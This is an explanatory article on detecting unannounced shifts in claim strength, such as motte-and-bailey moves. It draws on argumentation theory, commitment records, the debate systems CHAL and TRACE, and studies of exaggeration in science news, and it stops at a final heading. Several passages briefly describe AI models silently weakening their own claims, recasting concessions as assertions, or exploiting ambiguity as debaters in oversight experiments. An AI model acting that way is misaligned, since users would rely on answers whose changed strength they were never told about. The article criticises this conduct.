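# Training language models to track changes in claim strength during an argument

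## What claim strength is, and when changing it is a fault

Claim strength is how much a statement commits its speaker to. A speaker commits to more by sounding more certain, covering more cases, asserting a larger effect, or asserting a cause rather than only an association. People raise and lower the strength of their claims throughout an argument, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do the same when they debate a question or rewrite someone else's text. Much of this is harmless, and some of it is good reasoning. A change is a fault when the speaker continues as if the claim's strength had not changed.

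In an invented council meeting, a councillor named Joan says, "Any staff will get more done on a four-day week." Peter objects that her evidence is a single trial, that the firms volunteered for it, and that no hospital or bus depot took part. "All I'm saying," Joan replies, "is that some firms in the trial got at least as much done in four days as in five." Peter accepts that, and the meeting moves on. Half an hour later, when the overtime budget comes up, Joan says, "We've already settled that any staff get more done in four days, so we can cut overtime."

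Joan's reply to Peter is a retreat, a move from a stronger claim to a weaker one. Her remark about overtime is an escalation, which is the reverse. Both are unannounced shifts because she presents each new claim as the one she has been making all along.

### The dimensions of strength

Joan's bold and modest claims differ in several respects at once. The pairs below vary one at a time.

| What varies | Stronger | Weaker |
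| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | A four-day week will raise output here. | A four-day week may raise output here. |
| Scope | Every firm in the trial kept up its output. | Some firms in the trial kept up their output. |
| Degree | Output rose sharply. | Output rose slightly. |
| Kind of relation | The shorter week raised output. | Output was higher at firms with a shorter week. |

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty or scope of a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "in this sample". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for words like "may" and "could". It lists verbs such as "suggest" and attributions such as "according to" as other markers of certainty.

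Spotting hedges is easier than ranking them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring how assertive a statement is, from 0 to 1, which sets part of the ranking in advance. It ranks "almost certain" above "very good chance", which few people would dispute, but it also ranks "likely" above "probable", which many readers would probably consider equal. Readers also can't learn much from the mere presence of a hedge. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged articles from a range of journals and found hedges almost everywhere in most fields. It rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Depending on the journal, "may" could be house style or a real warning.

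Degree and certainty overlap. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) classifies "approximately 50%" and "mainly observed for" under certainty, while the table above would put the first under degree and the second under scope. Checking for such words matters more than how they are classified. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific writing, claims that were more overstated contained more words like "will" and "guaranteed", more words like "fully" and "completely", and more exact numbers, but slightly fewer verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate". A checker that looked only for such verbs would have missed the words and numbers that became more common.

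A single verb can turn a claim about association into a claim about cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) graded 185 claims from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, on a three-rung scale of causal strength. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. For example, researchers often write that a network "encodes" a property when they have shown only that they can decode it from the network's activity. The paper attributes this mismatch to a lack of shared terminology and does not treat it as evidence that the experiments are unreliable.

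Rewording a claim can also strengthen it in some respects and weaken it in others. Wührl and colleagues give a real example. A research paper reported, with high certainty, a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The popular version changed fathers to parents, adolescents to kids, and the correlation to a cause of eating disorders, but it said only that talking to kids about their weight "could" have this effect. The popular version is stronger in scope and in the kind of relation, but weaker in certainty. Neither version entails the other, so there is no good answer to which is stronger overall, and any single score would depend on an arbitrary choice of how much weight to give each difference.

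Joan's retreat is simpler. She weakens the scope, degree and kind of relation, but asserts the modest claim with the same certainty as the bold one. A model that checked only for words like "may" would therefore miss the retreat.

People who label such differences often disagree, so the studies report a coefficient of agreement beyond chance, usually Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. If two annotators agree on 80% of items, but would have agreed on 75% by chance because one label is so common, kappa is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.2. Wührl and colleagues got about 0.2 for each of causality, certainty and generality. Belem and colleagues, who asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, got an alpha of about 0.25. These figures are low, and a model trained on one person's labels will learn much that is particular to that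 person's judgment.

### Shackel's castle

Joan asserts a bold claim, defends a modest one and then returns to the bold one. This is a motte-and-bailey, a term the philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by good land behind a ditch, the bailey. Nobody chose to live in the tower because it was dark and dank, but the owners withdrew to it under serious attack and returned to the land when the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the position the speaker wants but can only lightly defend, and the motte is the dull position that withstands attack.

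Shackel was criticizing postmodernist writers, and his fullest example is Michel Foucault. Foucault made striking claims about truth, including that truth is already power. He also told readers to understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for the word, the striking claims become ordinary remarks about institutions. A defender can retreat to those remarks under criticism and go back to talking about truth afterwards. Shackel also charges that postmodernism as a whole works like this. He admits he does not defend that charge in detail, but the concept does not depend on it.

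Shackel chose the word "doctrine" deliberately. Nine years later, when other writers had taken up the idea and were calling it a motte-and-bailey fallacy, he objected that a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions and so cannot be a fallacy. The doctrine creates an opportunity for fallacies, the crudest of which has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". If one adherent always asserts the bold claims and another always defends the modest ones, neither has argued badly, but in Shackel's view critics can still criticize them for the doctrine they share.

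The popular version of "motte and bailey" is narrower. Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), which did most to spread the term, describes a sequence of moves in which someone makes a bold statement, retreats to a modest one when challenged and claims to have meant that all along, then returns to the bold one when the argument is over. This version is more useful for following a conversation because it concerns what someone did with their claims, turn by turn. It also answers an objection in *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a philosophy blog post, to Shackel's claim that the diagnosis is invariably fatal to a doctrine. The post replies that philosophical positions normally have a firm core surrounded by guesses and suggestions, and that people explore new ground by holding such positions. How defensible a position is also depends on who is defending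 it. The fault is what Shackel calls "systematic vacillation", which happens only in an actual exchange.

Equivocation is a different fault, though the two often occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as an argument that uses a term at least twice, in different senses, and relies on the ambiguity. In its example, someone concludes that death is happiness because both can be called "the end of life". The phrase means the point where life stops when applied to death, and the purpose of living when applied to happiness. Joan doesn't equivocate, because "any staff" and "some firms in the trial" are different words with their ordinary meanings. But a motte-and-bailey can rely on equivocation when one sentence has both a bold and a trivial reading. Shackel calls such a sentence a Troll's Truism. One of his examples is "Morality is socially constructed",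 which sounds like a denial that anything is really right or wrong until the speaker explains that "morality" means people's beliefs about right and wrong. Debaters in OpenAI's experiments on AI oversight exploited ambiguity in much the same way.

"No true Scotsman" is also a related move. The philosopher Antony Flew imagined a Scot who reads about a terrible crime in England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later the same newspaper reports a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen, and the reader concludes that no true Scotsman would do such a thing. The claim still sounds universal, but it is now empty, because the word "true" lets him exclude every counterexample by definition. Joan would be making this move if a bus depot tried the four-day week and got less done, and she said that it had not been on a proper four-day week. She would never need to retreat to a modest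 claim or return from one. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, points out that context can make the move legitimate, for instance in a dispute about how to classify or define something. Some arrangements are four-day weeks in name only. Flew also said that the reader should have withdrawn the claim and perhaps fallen back on a weaker one about most Scots, or some.

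### What the modest claim does for the bold one

Call Joan's bold claim S, for strong, and her modest claim W, for weak. S entails W: if any staff get more done in four days, then some of the firms in the trial must have got at least as much done. Suppose Peter arrived at the meeting without having read the trial report, and gave S a probability of 0.2 and W a probability of 0.9. Joan then convinces him completely of W. Because S entails W, the cases in which both are true are simply the cases in which S is true, so his new probability for S should be

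P(S given W) = P(S) / P(W) = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

Joan has won her point and made the claim she cares about roughly two percentage points more likely, but half an hour later she treats that claim as settled.

Refutation does not carry over either. Suppose a hospital tries the four-day week, gets less done, and so refutes S. What remains of W is the 0.7 of probability that lay outside S, out of a remaining total of 0.8:

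P(W given not S) = (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.8 ≈ 0.88.

W has hardly moved from 0.9. If Peter now waved the trial away as worthless, he would be making an error that mirrors Joan's.

Establishing W multiplies the probability of S by 1 / P(W), so the more probable W already was, the less establishing it supports S. If Peter had given W a probability of only 0.4, Joan's proof of W would have raised his probability for S from 0.2 to 0.5. A good motte is a claim that almost everyone already accepts, so defending it barely raises the probability of the bailey.

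The calculation assumes that Peter learns only W. If Joan proves W with figures showing that output rose at every firm, in every line of work, he should count those figures as direct evidence for S. The calculation also depends on the entailment between S and W, so it does not apply to pairs like the one about parents and weight.

### Changing a claim openly

Joan could instead have answered Peter, "Fair enough, not any staff. But some firms in the trial got at least as much done in four days." She would then have defended the same modest claim. This is an announced revision, a change of claim that the speaker acknowledges, and it is what an objection is supposed to produce. Peter would know that Joan had accepted his point about the hospitals. Everyone at the table would know that she had dropped the bold claim, and she could not say that the matter was settled when the overtime budget came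 up.

In the unannounced version, Peter and Joan end up discussing the same sentence, but they get there differently. Peter grants W, and Joan later counts his concession towards S. His objection to S drops out of the discussion, though nobody has answered it. A bystander who takes Joan's word for it will treat as certain a claim that, on Peter's starting figures, should have a probability of 0.22.

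A model that learned to treat every change of strength as a fault would therefore penalise people for conceding good points. According to *a motte and bailey ambiguity*, someone has not committed a motte-and-bailey if they fall back to a safer claim and stay there, or if they return to the bold claim with a new defence and then stand by it. If Joan had returned after half an hour with a study of four-day weeks in hospitals and bus depots, the right response would have been to read the study. Joan is at fault because she comes back with nothing new and claims an agreement that nobody gave. *mottes and baileys in ai discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such switches would be harder to get away with if people had to write down their central claim. The same idea is behind a commitment record, which is a running list of what each speaker has asserted, conceded and withdrawn.

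A revision can be wrong even when the writer announces it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) separates claim strength from evidential support. A new qualification may correct an overclaim or preserve a genuine limitation, but it may also introduce a doubt that isn't in the source. Confident language does not prove that a claim is overstated. If the trial had covered hospitals and depots and found the same gains there, Joan would have been honest in openly weakening her claim, but the new claim would have been weaker than the evidence supported.

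The definition also covers changes made in good faith. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, admits to making the switch in private thought uncomfortably often, with only a faint feeling when it happens. The commenter adds that accusing such people tends to make them defensive when they might otherwise have noticed the change.

### When the critic has misread

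The critic may be the one who changed the claim. Suppose Joan had opened with "A four-day week can get more out of staff", and Peter heard "any staff". When she explained what she meant, he would think she was retreating, though her claim had not changed. Replacing a modest claim with a bolder one that is easier to refute is a straw man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one person holds that industrialization causes global warming, and an opponent refutes the claim that industrialization causes all the ills of mankind.

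People do this sincerely. In *defense escalation*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) describes how he and Eric Loken criticised the methods of a study on fertility and the colour of women's clothing. The researchers defended themselves against the suggestion that they had probably tried many analyses and kept the one that worked. Gelman says he had explicitly said that he was not suggesting this, and he thinks they really believed he was.

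An accusation of motte-and-bailey can become impossible to answer once a critic has settled on it. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a hypothetical case in which some people consistently hold a sensible view, others consistently hold a crazy one, and others assert the crazy view but retreat to the sensible one when challenged. The consistently sensible people can produce any number of quotations in their defence, but the critic will call each one a "motte". Alexander predicted the resulting stalemate, in which one side complains of a motte-and-bailey and the other complains that its opponent is attacking only the weakest version of its view.

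The objection is decisive against charges that lump many speakers together. It is much weaker when one person made all the statements and there is a record of the words, as with Joan, who said "any staff" twice. The hard cases are those where the first statement was vague. "A four-day week makes staff more productive" might mean all staff, most staff or the staff in the trial, and you can't tell which from a transcript. It is then sensible to ask the speaker, and Alexander advises pinning down the exact proposition before arguing about it. It also helps to look at how the speaker uses the claim. The fact that some firms in a trial managed in four days is no reason to cut a council's overtime budget, so Joan's proposal depends on the bold claim even if she says she meant a weaker one.

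### Calibration, faithfulness and consistency

Three different standards apply to the strength of a claim, and a speaker or a model can meet one while failing another.

Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the speaker turns out to be right. If Joan is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the things she calls 80% likely are true. Calibration can't be judged from a single statement, only from a whole body of them. Faithfulness to a source's certainty means that a summary or paraphrase sounds as sure as the original, whether or not the original was right. A mismatch is a certainty distortion. Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate both from calibration and from whether a claim is true. Consistency across turns means that a speaker either keeps a claim at the same strength or says that its strength has changed.

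If Cllr Joan Hill says at a meeting that "any staff get more done in four days", minutes that attribute those words to her are faithful, even though her claim is badly supported. Minutes that soften the claim to "may get more done" are closer to the evidence but misreport what she said. Had she repeated the original claim word for word all evening, she would have been consistent but no better calibrated. Conversely, a language model's stated confidence may match its accuracy over thousands of separate questions, yet the model may still shift from "some firms" to "any staff" within a single conversation. Scoring each answer separately would not detect this shift, because it doesn't involve comparing the two claims.

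## Rules for recording what each speaker has claimed, and for flagging a change

Joan's remark about overtime works only if nobody can check what she and Peter said half an hour earlier. In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described a way to keep track of such statements. He thought the textbooks of his day handled fallacies badly, and he wanted to explain many of them as breaches of the rules of a dialogue. Course notes on the book from McMaster University give begging the question as an example. Formal logic can't account for that fallacy, because a circular argument can be valid. The fault depends on what the other person has already accepted. Hamblin therefore gave each speaker a commitment store, a list of the statements the speaker currently stands behind, and wrote rules for how each move in a dialogue changes the lists.

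Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviewed the systems that grew out of this work and found that they broadly agree on these rules:

- Claiming a statement adds it to the speaker's list.
- Conceding a statement also adds it to the speaker's list.
- Asking why a statement is true changes nothing.
- Retracting a statement removes it.
- Giving reasons for a statement adds at least the reasons.

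Each move changes only the speaker's own list, so under these rules Peter does not commit himself to a claim by leaving it unchallenged. The lists hold public positions, which may differ from private beliefs. Prakken's example is a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. A model can therefore keep such a record, for itself or for a user, without first determining what either believes.

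### When a speaker may take something back

A discussion that ends in agreement needs at least one retraction, because one side must give up its claim or the other its doubt. But if people can retract whatever they like, nobody can build an argument. Peter could grant a premise, wait for Joan to draw her conclusion, and then withdraw the premise. Players in one of Hamblin's systems can do this forever. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe tried to solve this problem in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe explains and extends their solution in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999). They allow most retractions but attach consequences that depend on the kind of commitment and how strict the discussion is.

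The rules separate assertions from concessions. A speaker who asserts a statement has to defend it if challenged, but a speaker who only concedes it lets the other side use it as a premise without having to defend it. If Peter concedes that some firms in the trial kept up their output, Joan can argue from that, but she can't demand that he prove it. Krabbe calls such a demand a subtle kind of straw man.

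A speaker may retract an assertion without explaining why, because she is giving way to her opponent. If it was the thesis she set out to defend, she has lost that part of the discussion, and if it was one of her reasons, other reasons are withdrawn with it. Suppose Joan argues that the council's staff would get as much done in four days because staff at the trial firms did and the council works much as those firms do. Peter questions the comparison and Joan withdraws it. The trial result can't support her conclusion alone, so it is withdrawn too, along with anything she had said to support the comparison. Peter would be attacking a straw man if he went on disputing the trial figures. Joan still holds her conclusion and can offer a new argument for it. Krabbe later accepted a correction from the argumentation researcher Chris Reed that limits the rule to reasons that depend on each other.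 Joan would therefore keep a separate reason, such as a second trial in a town hall.

Concessions vary in how easily a speaker can withdraw them. In a relaxed discussion, a speaker can take some back freely. Others are presumptions, which the speaker needs a reason to abandon, and a few are fixed for the whole discussion. Anyone who concedes all the premises of an argument, including the unstated ones, must also concede its conclusion. If Peter wants to avoid the conclusion, he has to withdraw a premise, and then perhaps something that supported it, until he reaches a statement he is free to give up. If Peter refuses to concede a point that Joan thinks his position clearly implies, Walton and Krabbe let her demand a short, strict exchange about it. If she wins, Peter has to concede the point, and he can take it back later only if he also gives up one of the premises she used to win. If she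 loses, he concedes nothing and the general discussion resumes.

Hamblin's system has a move, "Resolve", with which one speaker can require another to drop one of two contradictory statements. In Krabbe's illustration, a man who says he never answers questions has to admit that he has just answered one, and he openly weakens his claim to "Well, sometimes." Peter cannot use this move against Joan, because her bold claim entails her modest one and she can consistently hold both.

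### Joan's claims, turn by turn

The record below therefore adds the strength of each claim. The first five turns come from the council meeting. The sixth is a better ending, in which Joan backs down after Peter objects.

| Turn | Speaker | Claim | Certainty | Scope | Degree | Relation | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Joan | Any staff will get more done on a four-day week. | Firm | Any staff | More | Cause | Asserted |
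| 2 | Peter | No hospital or bus depot took part in the trial. | Firm | The trial | – | – | Asserted, to challenge 1 |
| 3 | Joan | Some firms in the trial got at least as much done in four days. | Firm | Some firms in the trial | At least as much | Association | Asserted; 1 neither defended nor withdrawn |
| 4 | Peter | Agrees with 3. | Firm | Some firms in the trial | At least as much | Association | Conceded; 1 still in dispute |
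| 5 | Joan | We've settled that any staff get more done, so we can cut overtime. | Firm | Any staff | More | Cause | Asserted as agreed; Peter never conceded it |
| 6 | Joan | We agreed only about some firms in the trial. I take back the rest. | Firm | Some firms in the trial | At least as much | Association | 3 stands; 1 and 5 retracted, with the argument for cutting overtime |

Joan's retreat becomes visible at turn 3, when she answers a challenge to her first claim with a claim that is weaker in scope, degree and relation. The first claim stays on her list undefended. She has done nothing wrong yet, since she may be about to defend it. At turn 5 she returns to a claim as strong as her first, although she has given no new reason for it.

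Without strength labels, turn 3 would look like another claim compatible with the first. Turn 5 would be even harder to assess. A record of exact sentences might show that Peter never accepted the words "any staff", but people rarely repeat themselves exactly, so the record keeper has to decide which earlier claim Joan is restating, and both claims are about output in a four-day week. Minutes that said only "Productivity in four-day week: agreed" would support Joan.

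The record also needs to keep statements that speakers have withdrawn. The basic rules delete a retracted statement, so after turn 6 Joan's list would look as if she had never made the bold claim. Readers could still use the list to tell what she is now answerable for, but not to find a change in what she has claimed.

If Joan were more careful, she could escalate without repeating the bold claim. Suppose she had said at turn 5, "Some firms in the trial got as much done in four days, so we can cut overtime." Peter has already conceded the first half of that sentence. But in Walton and Krabbe's system, someone who gives an argument also asserts its unstated premises, and this argument needs something like "The council's staff will manage as well as those firms did." Adding this premise to the record exposes the escalation. Because the premise is a guess, the record-keeper should label it as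 inferred until Joan accepts or rejects it.

### Two systems that keep such records

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) introduces CHAL, a debate system for questions where better reasoning could in principle overturn any answer. Each debater is a language model that keeps a structured record of its thesis and of the definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims that support it. Each supporting item has a declared strength between 0 and 1, with a justification. A claim can't be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If Joan gave 0.3 to the assumption that a council resembles the trial firms, any claim that rested on it could have a strength of at most 0.3.

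Debaters question each other's records, and an inflated strength is an obvious thing to challenge. The defender must refute the challenge, concede it or defer. Another model then scores both sides and rules for the challenger or the defender, or leaves the matter unresolved if the scores are close. A defender who wins gets a boost, and one who loses must weaken something in the record. If the matter is unresolved, the defender adds an uncertainty. In the private revision that follows, debaters can't raise the strength of an existing item on their own initiative.

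Giovannelli and Kent compute the strength of the thesis itself from its n active claims:

thesis strength = average claim strength × n / (n + 1).

In this default version, a thesis with a single claim can never exceed 0.5, which is meant to reward broad support. But two claims at 0.9 give 0.60, while nine at 0.7 give 0.63, so a debater can score higher by making more claims with lower confidence. Retraction also works differently from Walton and Krabbe's rule. The system sets a retracted item to 0 and leaves it out of later calculations, so it no longer limits the claims that depended on it. If Joan retracted the 0.3 assumption and her claim had other support, the claim's ceiling would rise even though she had just lost part of her argument.

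CHAL's numbers represent confidence, which often falls as claims get stronger and rises as they get weaker. Peter began by giving Joan's modest claim a probability of 0.9 and her bold one 0.2. A debater who retracts a bold claim and adds a modest one can properly declare a higher number, which would make the retreat look like progress. Someone would have to compare the wording to notice the retreat.

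Giovannelli and Kent tested how the design of a debate affects its outcome. They used OpenAI's o4-mini for every role and ran most setups ten times, with five rounds per run. In debates on whether free will exists, an "Empiricist" beat a "Supernaturalist" when the judging model scored logic alone or logic and ethics together, but lost when it scored ethics alone, though the arguments were similar. Adding a third debater, a "Phenomenologist", made all the debaters' final positions vary less between runs. They also ran one debate on each of three topics, mainly as a demonstration. The experiments suggest that CHAL responds to its settings, but they can't establish that the declared strengths came to match the evidence, because the questions have no agreed answers to check against. The change of winner also suggests that a model's ruling on overclaiming may depend on the standards it has to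 apply.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent may not save a memory or go ahead with a plan until the claim behind it has a record that includes a verdict. The record also holds the text of the claim, its type, the reasons and unstated assumptions behind it, the objections and the missing evidence. Each type of claim has its own standard of evidence. One example in the paper separates an association, the effect of an intervention and a recommendation in an argument about music lessons. Joan makes all three types of claim when she goes from output at the trial firms to what a shorter week would do and then to the overtime budget.

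In TRACE, nobody can edit a stored record. A correction is a new revision that links to the old one, so both the stronger and the weaker version of a claim stay available. Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A forecasting model assigns high confidence to a plan, although its own measures show that the situation is unfamiliar. The agent postpones the decision, gets an observation from a drone, adds a revised claim and chooses another route. Chang and Chang leave testing to future work. TRACE looks like a better starting point than CHAL for tracking changes in claim strength, because it keeps old versions and separates association from cause, but there is no evidence yet that models can fill in the records reliably.

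### Asking, naming and accepting

When the record shows that a claim has changed, the model has to decide whether to mention it. At turn 3, the best response is probably to ask, "Do you still think this holds for any staff, or only for the firms in the trial?" If Joan says "any staff", she still has to defend that claim to Peter. If she says "only those firms", she has openly revised her claim, and nobody will base an overtime budget on the old one. The question is also fair to a speaker who was vague at first or was misheard.

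By turn 5, asking a question is not enough, because Joan has said that Peter agreed with her and a decision about money is about to follow from that. A model taking part in the meeting should state the change: "Peter agreed that some firms in the trial got as much done. He hasn't agreed that any staff would. Is there more evidence for the wider claim?" Here the model quotes the record and leaves Joan room to produce a new study, without guessing at her motives or using the term "motte-and-bailey".

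If Joan says, "Fair enough, not any staff," the model should accept the concession. Under Krabbe's rules she does not have to justify it. The only useful follow-up is to check whether anything else, such as the overtime cut, depended on the claim she dropped.

Many changes don't need to be flagged. A change matters when somebody has relied on the earlier claim or is about to rely on the new one. This test adapts a point from Krabbe, who worries most about retractions of statements that the other side was counting on. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies* (1992) observes that people in a debate are really trying to persuade a third party, such as an audience or a referee. Debaters have less reason to answer an opponent's question candidly, so the third party needs to see the quotations.

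A model should hold its own claims to a stricter standard, since it can look up what it said and doesn't have to guess what it meant to defend. If it switches to a weaker claim without saying so, a user who has already copied the first answer into a budget won't know that anything is wrong. The model should state the old claim, the new one, the reason for the change and anything else it must withdraw as a result: "I said that any staff would get more done. The trial shows only that some firms kept up their output, so I withdraw the wider claim and the overtime savings I estimated from it." To make a claim stronger, the model should say what new evidence supports it. If there is none, it should go back to the weaker wording.

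Models should also watch for concessions that turn into assertions. Suppose a user says, "Assume for now that the four-day week works," and the model agrees. If ten turns later it writes, "Since the four-day week works, you can cut overtime," it is asserting something it accepted only for the sake of argument. A record that labels the model's earlier agreement as a concession would show the change even if the wording stayed the same.

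### What a wrong accusation costs

False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose 5% of the restatements a model checks are unannounced shifts, and the model detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless restatements. Out of 1,000 restatements, it would flag 40 real shifts and 95 harmless restatements, so only about 30% of its flags would be right. These rates are invented, but a model trained on human labels will probably make many mistakes because annotators agree poorly about differences in strength.

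If the model only asks what the speaker means, 95 people have to answer an unnecessary question, but if it accuses them of changing their claim, they have to defend their honesty over a change they didn't make, and anyone listening may believe the model. Krabbe gives a small example of such an argument, in which one person insists "You said so yourself!" and the other keeps denying it. Quoting both statements makes a mistake easier to correct. But a model that only ever asks will not challenge the 40 real shifts firmly enough, so it should name the change when the words are on record and something depends on them.

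On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. One of the spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that replaced "any staff" with "some firms" without saying so would fall short of this value, because the user wouldn't learn that it now doubted its first answer.

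*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance that a model may raise considerations a user has overlooked, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But the model shouldn't act as though the user had already reached a conclusion that it only predicts. By the same reasoning, a model may predict that Joan will narrow her claim if someone presses her, but it should not record the narrower claim as hers.

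Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. The constitution's approach would presumably rely more on a model's honesty and judgment than on a rule about when to flag. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Turn 5 would be one of the obvious examples, since Joan misreports an agreement that is on record. Turn 3 would teach more, because Joan may be retreating or only explaining what she meant.

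## Judging which version is stronger: revised research papers and science news

Keeping a record like the one of Joan's claims requires deciding which of two statements is stronger. Researchers have mostly studied that decision in written text, where both versions are available to compare, and they began with hedges. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, research groups built systems to find hedges and work out which words each one covered. Such a system can detect an added "may", but it can't detect a change in strength when an author revises "The algorithm is studied in this paper" to "The algorithm is proposed in this paper", because neither sentence contains a hedge.

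### First and final versions of a paper

Tan and Lee (2014), in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, took that example from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers and often replace them with revised versions. They reasoned that because strength is relative, revisions are a natural place to look for differences in it. They gathered the papers submitted in 2011, almost 40% of which had more than one version, and lined up the first version of each with the last. They matched sections by title, and then sentences by the words they shared in the same order, giving rare words more weight. This produced about 108,000 closely matching sentence pairs from abstracts and introductions.

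Annotators had to call the second sentence of a pair stronger if it did any of the following:

- It strengthened the degree of some aspect of the first sentence, for instance by changing "better" to "best" or removing "possibly".
- It added evidence or justification. Extra detail did not count.
- It made the authors' work sound more impressive in some other way, such as more important, novel or widely applicable.

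The reverse changes made a sentence weaker. Annotators could also answer that the strength had not changed or that they couldn't tell. The latter was the right answer if a sentence had become both stronger and weaker. These rules cover more than claim strength, because an author who adds evidence supports a claim better without necessarily committing to more.

Tan and Lee chose non-experts as annotators because technical claims often reach people outside the field, and hired them through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They collected nine labels for each of 500 pairs. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.242. At least five of the nine annotators agreed on 386 pairs, labeling 194 stronger, 93 weaker and 99 unchanged. Kappa for those pairs was still only 0.322.

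The majority's judgment was sometimes surprising. One paper first described its data as coming "from numerics and experiments". The final version specified "one experimental data set" and limited the numerical data to a special case. Most annotators called this stronger because it was more specific, although the instructions had told them to ignore mere detail. In another pair, a theorem about anything "sufficiently homogeneous" was revised to require that the thing also be "not totally disconnected". Most annotators again chose "stronger", and one wrote that the new words sounded more impressive. But the added condition narrowed the theorem, because "if A, then C" entails "if A and B, then C", and the reverse doesn't hold.

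More annotators would not have corrected these labels, because the annotators shared the same mistake. Their mistake also casts some doubt on the two-to-one ratio of strengthened to weakened sentences, since authors often add detail when they revise. A model trained on the majority labels could learn to miss when a claim has been weakened. Suppose Joan changed "A four-day week raises output" to "A four-day week raises output in offices with flexible hours and low staff turnover". She would sound better informed while claiming less. Checking which claim entails the other is safer. Joan's first claim entails her second, so the first is stronger.

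### From the journal to the newspaper

Press releases, the summaries that universities and journals send to reporters, supply a different kind of pair. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the journal article behind it and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the article's text in one of three ways. Of the press releases, 40% gave more direct advice than the article did, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% drew more conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

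Most news stories repeated an exaggeration if it was in the press release, and most did not add one if the release had none. The Cardiff University group found the same pattern for causal claims in two further samples. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers a sample from leading journals, and *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers a new sample from the same universities.

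| Press releases | Causal claim exaggerated in the press release | Exaggerated in news when the press release was | Exaggerated in news when it wasn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

None of the three studies found clear evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage either. When a press release included a caveat about its causal claim, the odds that a news story also had one were about 9.5 times higher.

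The coders in these studies agreed with each other far more than Tan and Lee's annotators did. In the 2014 study, two people independently coded the same texts and reached a kappa of 0.88. They followed a detailed protocol and spent three to four hours on each set of article, press release and news stories. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but trained people can evidently apply narrow written rules consistently.

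Rules that people can apply consistently may still measure the wrong thing. Bratton and colleagues found no significant association between exaggerated advice in press releases and exaggerated advice in news, and they suspect that their definition of exaggeration was the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much. If the research paper didn't include that warning, the coders would have had to record it as an exaggeration.

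The link between press releases and news is only a correlation, so Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 press releases. For some releases, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, using "may" or "is associated with" for observational studies and a direct causal claim for experiments. In news about the releases assigned to receive these suggestions, 56% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% for the rest. The main claims in the stories hardly differed. Many of the other releases already had suitable wording, so the trial was a weak test. When the researchers compared releases by their final wording instead, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did, compared with 32% if it did not, but this comparison was not randomised. The trial's rule is still useful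 for training a model because, under it, a hedge on a well-supported causal claim is also a mismatch.

All the exaggeration rates use the journal article as the baseline, so a press release that repeats an exaggerated claim from the article counts as faithful. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of 168 journal articles with correlational evidence made causal claims.

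### A ladder of causal claims

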